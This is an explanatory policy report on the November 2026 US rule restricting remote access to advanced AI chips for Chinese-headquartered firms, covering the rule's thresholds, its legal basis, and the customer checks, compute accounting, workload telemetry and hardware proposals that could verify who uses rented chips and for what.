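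Location checks could have settled part of the case much sooner. If every chip sold to Megaspeed had been required to respond to a nearby landmark server, investigators would have known by 2024 which chips were outside China and which did not respond. They could then have inspected the sites where the unresponsive chips were supposed to be.

If location checks had placed every chip in Malaysia or Indonesia, they would have cleared Megaspeed of moving the chips to China, but they would not have shown who rented them or whether someone in China controlled the company. BIS's stated reason for the listing was the risk of diversion to unauthorised "end uses or users". That wording could cover a server in Shanghai or a customer there, so the public cannot tell from it which one investigators have evidence of. Checks that start now also cannot show where a chip was in 2024.

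### The law before November 2026

BIS advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. The customer gets the results of a calculation while the machine stays where it is.

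The October 2023 rule made this less certain. It required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" that was a Chinese company or a subsidiary of one. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the requirement still held. But the rule did not specify whether a Malaysian company's chips were "for" a Chinese firm that only rented them.

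In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS addressed suppliers to cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese-headquartered firms. BIS told these suppliers to treat such training as a warning sign of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The statement did not create a general licence requirement for renting chips.

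BIS now says the 2023 rule covered some renting all along. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, it interprets "for an entity" to include a Chinese company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of the centre's computing power. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's advice that companies in violation should report themselves. National Law Review mocks this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. An operator that relied on the 2009 advice has a reasonable complaint, since BIS published the 50 per cent figure years after the operator signed its contracts.

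Nvidia seems to have used a similar figure as a guide. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that in early November Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator that complies can still break the new rule, which is based on the amount of computing power rather than a percentage.

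### Section 744.24

The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to advanced chips bound for data centres that provide, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer these chips, or machines containing them, if it has "knowledge" that they are going to such a data centre. The control applies to data centres in any foreign country, even if an American company runs them.

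Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one H100 gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold. National Law Review gives the equivalent numbers for other hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
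| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice as much. The new threshold also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. Renting 7,000 H100s for a month provides less computing than renting 700 for a year, but only the first arrangement exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

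BIS applies the threshold separately from the 50 per cent test. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to one Chinese company, it provides about 9.5 million TPP. This is below the new threshold, but the company is still the primary user under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and satisfy Nvidia's 51 per cent instruction while providing more than six times the threshold.

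Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the export rules' usual broad definition of knowledge applies here. The presumption against a supplier whose data centre refuses to provide customer information also applies if the data centre cannot provide it, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

Separate sites count together if they are "linked data centers". Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that these are facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. A digital link is enough, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting 1,000 H100s between two buildings and running them as one service.

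BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, which requires a licence even if no chip moves. For example, a Malaysian operator that bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks would need a licence to start renting 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai in March 2027. Suppliers that now ship chips without a licence have to warn the recipient about this duty, according to National Law Review. The seller in 2025 had no reason to give this warning, so some operators may not know that the rule applies to them.

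Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Counting from 19 November 2026, the period ends on 17 February 2027. Applying by then is not enough, and BIS, which expects about a hundred more applications a year, has not said what factors it will weigh. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. An operator without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like losing access to new chips than being ordered to disconnect its customers.

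### Hard cases

The licence threshold applies to a data centre or a group of linked ones, not to a customer's total. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, it gets about 23.7 million TPP, but each provider supplies only 7.9 million, so on the face of the text none of them needs a licence. But if one data centre rents 100 H100s to each of eight unrelated Chinese companies, it has to count all 800 and is over the threshold.

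A customer that splits its orders among three providers would have to connect the three sites to train one large model on all 1,500 chips, and the sites might then count as linked. The definition depends on how the sites operate, and Holland & Knight's account does not mention common ownership. Each provider could still say that it did not know about the other two. Splitting works better for running finished models, because each site can answer users' requests by itself.

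Splitting soon becomes impractical at a larger scale. Providing 1.2 million H100-equivalents in lots of 757 would take almost 1,600 unlinked data centres. Small Chinese developers could probably operate below the threshold, but the largest labs could not keep their present capacity by splitting it.

The rule clearly covers a Singapore subsidiary with a parent in Beijing. It is less clear whether it covers a company whose Chinese founders move its headquarters to Singapore, sell most of the shares to foreign funds and keep control through special voting rights. The licence requirement depends on the headquarters and the ultimate parent, but the instructions on customer checks also cover direct or indirect ownership *or control* by people in China. Holland & Knight thinks BIS reads "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. If so, the operator needs a licence for this customer, but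 would have to infer that from a note about record-keeping.

Using a middleman does not avoid the rule either. If a Thai company rents the chips and trains a model for a firm in Shanghai, the preamble treats the computing power as being provided "for" the Shanghai firm. The same applies if the Thai company only helps with the training or supplies the finished model. Suppose an Indian developer trains a model for its own business on 1,000 rented H100s and later sells a copy to one Chinese customer. Read literally, the preamble could count the whole cluster as provided for that customer, though the rule would apply only if the supplier knew about the sale. BIS may intend something narrower, but it should say so in the final rule.

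Commercial recommender systems are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and excludes anything that generates new content. A system that chooses the next video in an app would qualify, but not if it also wrote captions or if the same cluster were also used to train a chatbot. An enforcer cannot distinguish these cases by looking at the chips or timing their responses.

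As written, the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor could so try to rent the same number in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives it power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. WilmerHale argues that BIS now appears to be regulating a service provided by foreign companies as well. This objection is supported by BIS's earlier push for Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 law to foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services. BIS would have had less need of the bill if it already had that power.

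The bill has had some support from both parties but is not law. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The wording of section 744.24 gives BIS a partial answer. The section formally restricts the supply of chips for a certain use, and BIS has long required licences for goods because of what the recipient would do with them. That argument is strongest when a supplier ships new servers knowing that a Chinese company will rent them, and weaker when the servers have been in Johor for two years and only the customer changes. BIS's definition of an in-country transfer includes a change of end use, but a court would have to decide whether taking on a new cloud customer is the kind of change Congress had in mind. The 90-day requirement seems the hardest to defend, since BIS has not said which prohibition it is based on.

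Enforcement also depends on an agency that did not write the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the government. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will use the power it now has.

### Whether to control access at all

The argument for controlling remote access is that if Washington wants to limit the computing power Chinese labs have for frontier models, it makes little sense to stop a lab from buying 10,000 chips but let it rent them abroad. BIS also names specific dangers, including faster weapons development and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, none of which depends on where the chips are. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would add about six months to the American lead if the Commerce Department enforces it, but this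 figure depends on its uncertain estimate of rented chips.

Renting still has advantages over the alternatives. Inspectors can still reach a chip in a Malaysian data centre, and the operator can cut off a customer. Rental income also goes to companies that buy American hardware, while a ban gives Chinese labs another reason to buy from Huawei. Customer checks also impose costs on every foreign data centre that wants American chips, including the many with no Chinese customers.

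These are better arguments for licensing access than for leaving it unregulated. A licence can let a Chinese retailer rent chips on condition that the operator keeps records and disconnects the retailer if it misuses the chips, whereas an operator that needs no licence has no such obligation. Case-by-case review lets BIS approve rentals like this one and refuse others, but until it publishes its criteria, operators can't tell whether it will approve most applications or almost none.

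A strict policy would also increase the incentive to smuggle chips. National Law Review asks why anyone would have diverted chips into China when they could apparently sell the computing power there lawfully. If BIS refuses most licences, that alternative disappears, and Chinese buyers will probably pay more for chips they can hold in their own data centres. Operators in Malaysia without lawful Chinese customers would then have more reason to sell their idle servers to smugglers, and BIS would have more need for checks that show when a server has left.

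## Checking who uses rented chips and for what

Under section 744.24, whether a supplier needs a licence depends on who rents the chips, and a chip cannot establish that. When a customer logs in, the server checks a cryptographic key or password and runs the customer's program. This check shows only that someone has a credential for a particular account. If a Chinese firm buys a Singapore customer, the same key or password still works, because the sale changes only the company's share register.

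A user's internet address shows only where the connection enters the provider's network. An engineer in Shanghai can log in through a server in Singapore, and a data centre in Johor will record a Singapore address. Timing the user's replies doesn't help, because a fast reply shows only that the machine that sent it is nearby, and that machine may be a relay. Even a user who is in Singapore may work for a company in Shanghai. The provider therefore has to start with company records.

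### Customer identity and ownership

Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter KYC checks for high-risk chip buyers, and a cloud provider could use the same procedure for renters. The provider would collect the customer's legal name, registration number, parent companies, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own the customer), along with their shareholdings. It would then check these names against the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists and the lists of military end users. Commercial platforms such as WireScreen search corporate filings automatically and can find a Chinese parent several companies up the ownership chain.

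The direct customer may also be a middleman. Katten advises data-centre owners to forbid resale to companies from restricted countries, reserve the right to audit or cut off a customer, and ask customers whether they will train models.

A careful check shows that a customer's declared ownership matches the records available that day. It can miss an owner who holds shares in someone else's name, or a recent sale that the platform's data does not yet include. Avellar and Grunewald describe the check as a screen before a sale, so a provider with long rentals would have to repeat it.

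The check also depends on the provider's honesty, and a provider that finds a problem loses revenue. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that accredited auditors confirm that companies did their checks and did not avoid learning awkward facts, for example by telling sales staff to discourage talk about end use. BIS could compare the customer reports with licences and shipping records to find buyers whose reports are missing. This works less well for rentals, because they do not appear in customs filings. An auditor would need bank records or another outside source to find a customer the provider left off its list.

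### Stated purpose and line of business

Next, the provider asks what the customer will use the chips for, and an auditor compares the answer with business registries, annual reports and financial statements. If a logistics company with annual revenue of $3 million rents 2,000 H100s at $2 per chip per hour, the bill is about $2.9 million a month, so someone else is probably paying.

This check can show that a customer's stated purpose is implausible, but it can't confirm a plausible one. A front company can call itself an AI developer. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate the check low. The check relies less on the provider if the auditor gets business records directly from official registries, but the provider still supplies the customer's name and usage.

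Avellar and Grunewald would limit the check to large customers to keep the burden down. They acknowledge that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing. A size limit would miss dangerous uses that need less.

### Capacity sold against capacity installed

A compute provisioning audit examines how much computing each customer received. The provider compiles its bills and its records of which chips it allocated to whom, and reports to BIS or an auditor twice a year. For each customer, it calculates:

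total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work reaches. A customer that runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days on 16-bit numbers, at 40 per cent utilisation, performs about 10^24 operations. If the provider cannot measure utilisation and assumes 20 per cent, its estimate would be half the true figure.

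Section 744.24 counts the TPP of the chips provided, so the auditor needs to know how many chips Chinese-owned customers had at the same time, which the allocation records can show. A six-month total does not include that number, though it would suit a licence that capped a customer's cumulative computing.

The auditor can then check whether the declared customers account for all the computing the data centre did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting, and one method is to count the hours chips were active. The table gives invented figures for a provider with 10,000 H100s over a 30-day month.

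| Invented record | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Installed capacity (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Out of service for repair | 200,000 |
| Metered as idle | 1,100,000 |
| Metered as active | 5,900,000 |
| Active hours matched to declared customers | 5,200,000 |
| Active hours matched to the provider's own work | 300,000 |
| Active hours matched to nobody | 400,000 |

The unmatched hours equal 556 chips running all month. They might come from free trials, failed jobs the provider did not charge for, or tests its engineers forgot to log. They might also come from a hidden customer, but no one can tell from the gap who that customer is or what it ran.

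The gap also doesn't show how many chips were in use at once. The same 400,000 chip-hours could be 2,000 chips running for 200 hours, far above the 757 H100s that a data centre can provide to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold. Suppose declared Chinese-owned customers already had 500 chips all month. If the unmatched work was also for a Chinese company, it would bring the total to 1,056 even if it ran on only 556 chips. The auditor should therefore ask for hourly allocation records before accepting that the provider is below the threshold.

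More use could be hidden in the idle hours, which are equivalent to 1,528 chips running all month. A provider that meters use with its own software can report a busy chip as idle. The electricity bill is a useful check because it comes from another company. If a busy chip draws 500 watts more than an idle one, the hours metered as active add 2,950 megawatt-hours, and using all the supposedly idle hours would add another 550. An auditor would probably notice an increase of almost a fifth, but changes in cooling could hide a smaller one.

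Even with a perfect match, the provider could have recorded a Shanghai firm's usage under a Malaysian customer's account. The auditor could ask a sample of customers to confirm their usage, which would expose an invented customer but not one that was cooperating with the provider. The auditor also needs a chip registry or an inspection to confirm the 10,000 figure, because work done on another 1,000 undeclared chips would not appear in the table.

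Comparing hours instead of operations avoids mistaking repeated calculations for a large hidden job. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of this repetition.

### Measuring what ran

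Allocation records show which account had a chip, but not what the chip was doing. Hardware measurements can help, because training and inference (running a finished model) place different demands on the chip. In training, the chip runs the model forward to get an output, then works backward to calculate how to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Inference needs only the forward pass.

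Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, to distinguish training from other work. Taking these readings once a second does not measurably slow the chip, whereas a monitoring method they cite, based on detailed profiling, adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to running time. The readings also do not reveal the customer's model or data. Their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate in 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from laptop chips to the B200.

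The classifier's false-positive rate was 3.06 per cent. If a provider had 5,000 chips that were only running finished models, one round of readings would wrongly flag about 150 of them. Repeated readings would help only if the errors did not recur on the same workloads.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on disguised training. It detected most kinds of disguise well, even when they were new to it, and caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several GPUs. Its detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 per cent against the hardest disguises, which they designed using knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked.

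These results are most useful to an honest provider that wants to check its customers, because a customer normally cannot alter the readings. They are much weaker evidence for BIS if the provider is dishonest, because a provider that controls the server's software can invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say that a system for checking providers would need tamper-resistant readings, signatures from a hardware key and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program.

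An auditor can avoid relying on the provider's software by measuring the electric current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200. They used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

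Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested each disguise on a detector trained on the other three. Three of the disguises were caught at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth was caught only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but that improvement may not carry over to new disguises because the rule was designed to catch this one.

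The probe requires physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, so other researchers would need to repeat the experiment on more chips and on servers where several chips work together.

Neither method identifies the customer, and section 744.24 counts chips whether the customer trains a model or only runs one. Measurements would be more useful for enforcing a licence that let a Chinese retailer run models but not train them than for enforcing the recommender exemption, because neither method was tested on distinguishing training a recommender from training a chatbot.

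### From a meter on the chip to a signed total

A more trustless system would have protected hardware count and sign the computing that each chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes such a system, known as FlexHEG. For a rented data centre, the check would work as follows:

1. **Count the operations.** A separate guarantee processor, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, tracks the chip's work. This processor is only proposed. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Ansari points out that Nvidia designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them.
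2. **Attach a receipt.** When one chip sends an intermediate result to another, its guarantee processor adds a verifiable receipt for the computing that went into it. Existing chips have keys that could sign such a receipt, but the receipt system is proposed.
3. **Combine the receipts.** The receiving chip's guarantee processor merges them with its own count, keeping a separate entry for each source. This is also proposed.
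4. **Calculate a total.** The system traces the receipts back to the random weights at the start of training and adds up the operations behind the finished model. This too is proposed.
5. **Assign the total to a customer.** The provider names the account that ordered the work, and the verifier groups accounts by ultimate parent. Providers already have the account records, but the hardware cannot confirm that they are true.
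6. **Check the total.** The verifier checks the signatures and compares the sum with the installed capacity and the declared customers. It sees amounts and identifiers, not the customer's data or model. Signature checking exists, but nobody can do this step until the earlier ones work.

The separate entries in step 3 prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 10 units of work and sends the result to chips B and C. Each does 5 more units and sends its result to chip D. If D adds the two incoming totals of 15, it counts A's work twice and gets 30. A log with one entry per source gives the correct total of 20. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a log for a million sources would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange.

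According to the same proposal, a developer could present one large training run as several smaller, unrelated ones. The log could include a hash of any outside data that enters the calculation, so that a verifier could look for weights carried over from one run to the next. The verifier would also need receipts from every chip, because a provider could do undeclared work on chips that don't produce them.

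Cankaya argues that totals reveal too little to stop covert AI development and proposes recording evidence of every piece of work. Devices on the data centre's network would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier would later pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to enter the matching data into an isolated system on site, which would re-run the work and report only whether it followed the rules. This could expose a chatbot that someone had declared as a recommender. But the design is still a working draft, and it needs a guarded building and much more cooperation than BIS can expect from an ordinary cloud provider.

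### Attested software and proofs about training

Attestation can also cover software. The chip signs a hash of the program it has loaded, and the verifier compares it with a list of approved programs. But most customers use general tools that can train almost any model, so the verifier learns little from knowing which tool is loaded. The approved program would have to measure the work and report its type or total computation. Ansari thinks workload attestation still needs research before regulators can rely on it. Large training runs are especially difficult to verify because they span thousands of chips, and the verifier needs evidence from all of them.

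A zero-knowledge proof would let a customer prove a mathematical claim about a model without revealing the model. The customer's computer must do a lot of extra computation to produce the proof, but the verifier can check it quickly. Recent tests have shown that such proofs are practical for some narrow claims.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each training step takes about 17 to 31 seconds. These times are only for fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model, using a method that trains a small set of added weights. At those speeds, one machine would take about 47 to 87 hours to prove 10,000 steps one after another. The verifier could check a combined proof of all the steps in about 0.13 seconds.

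*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. The developer commits to a fixed set of weights before the auditor chooses the test data, so the developer cannot tune the model to the test. The proof shows how the finished model performs on that data, but it leaves out the backward pass and the weight updates, so it does not show how much computing produced the model.

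Neither kind of proof shows who paid for the training or whether the customer also ran something else. A customer could provide a valid proof for a small permitted model while using most of its rented chips for another, so the auditor would still have to account for the remaining chip-hours.

### How ready the hardware is

Ansari reviewed proposals for governing AI through hardware and grouped them into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Each is rated on a four-point scale for how close it is to use, and some have more than one rating because their versions differ.

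| Rating | Meaning | Examples relevant to rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or working prototypes exist | Billing records, inspections, workload classification with a cooperative provider |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Customer checks, workload classification that resists deception |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Metering on the chip, workload attestation, proof of training |
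| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Training that can start only after several parties approve it cryptographically |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify an international treaty are the least mature. These include on-chip metering, proof of training and enforcement built into the hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread to enough chips.

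Ansari based the ratings on published research and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Some ratings are already changing. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion, but Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later.

The mismatch is less serious for BIS than for a treaty between rivals, because BIS can require customer records, audits and inspections as conditions of a licence, and all of these are possible now. Rival governments would have much less reason to accept records from each other's companies.

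### What customers and providers would have to reveal

Confidential computing also prevents the provider from looking inside the customer's programs. Hospitals have good reason to want this protection, but it can also hide a prohibited use. The provider can still count the chips and hours, and the pattern of power use may reveal whether the customer is training a model. To learn more, the provider would need the customer to run an approved monitoring program inside the protected environment.

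Outside measurements can also expose a customer's model. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models. Their detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many samples, so an auditor could sample more slowly and record far less detail than they did. Researchers would still have to test whether such recordings protect the customer's model.

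A Chinese company could split its rentals among several providers to stay below the threshold at each, and each provider would know only its own share. Shared records would reveal the total and give BIS a reason to ask whether the sites are linked. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system like the one financial institutions use to share signs of fraud.

But a cloud company's customer list and usage records would be valuable to its competitors. Replacing customers' names with hashes would offer little protection, because a competitor could hash the names of likely customers and look for matches. Providers could more safely report only large customers to an independent auditor, who would add up the totals and alert BIS when a company passed a set limit. Foreign providers might accept this more readily than sending their full customer lists to the US government.

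The auditor could combine a company's rentals only if the providers had identified the company correctly. If the company rented from three providers through three different front companies and hid that it owned them, the shared records would show three small, unrelated customers.
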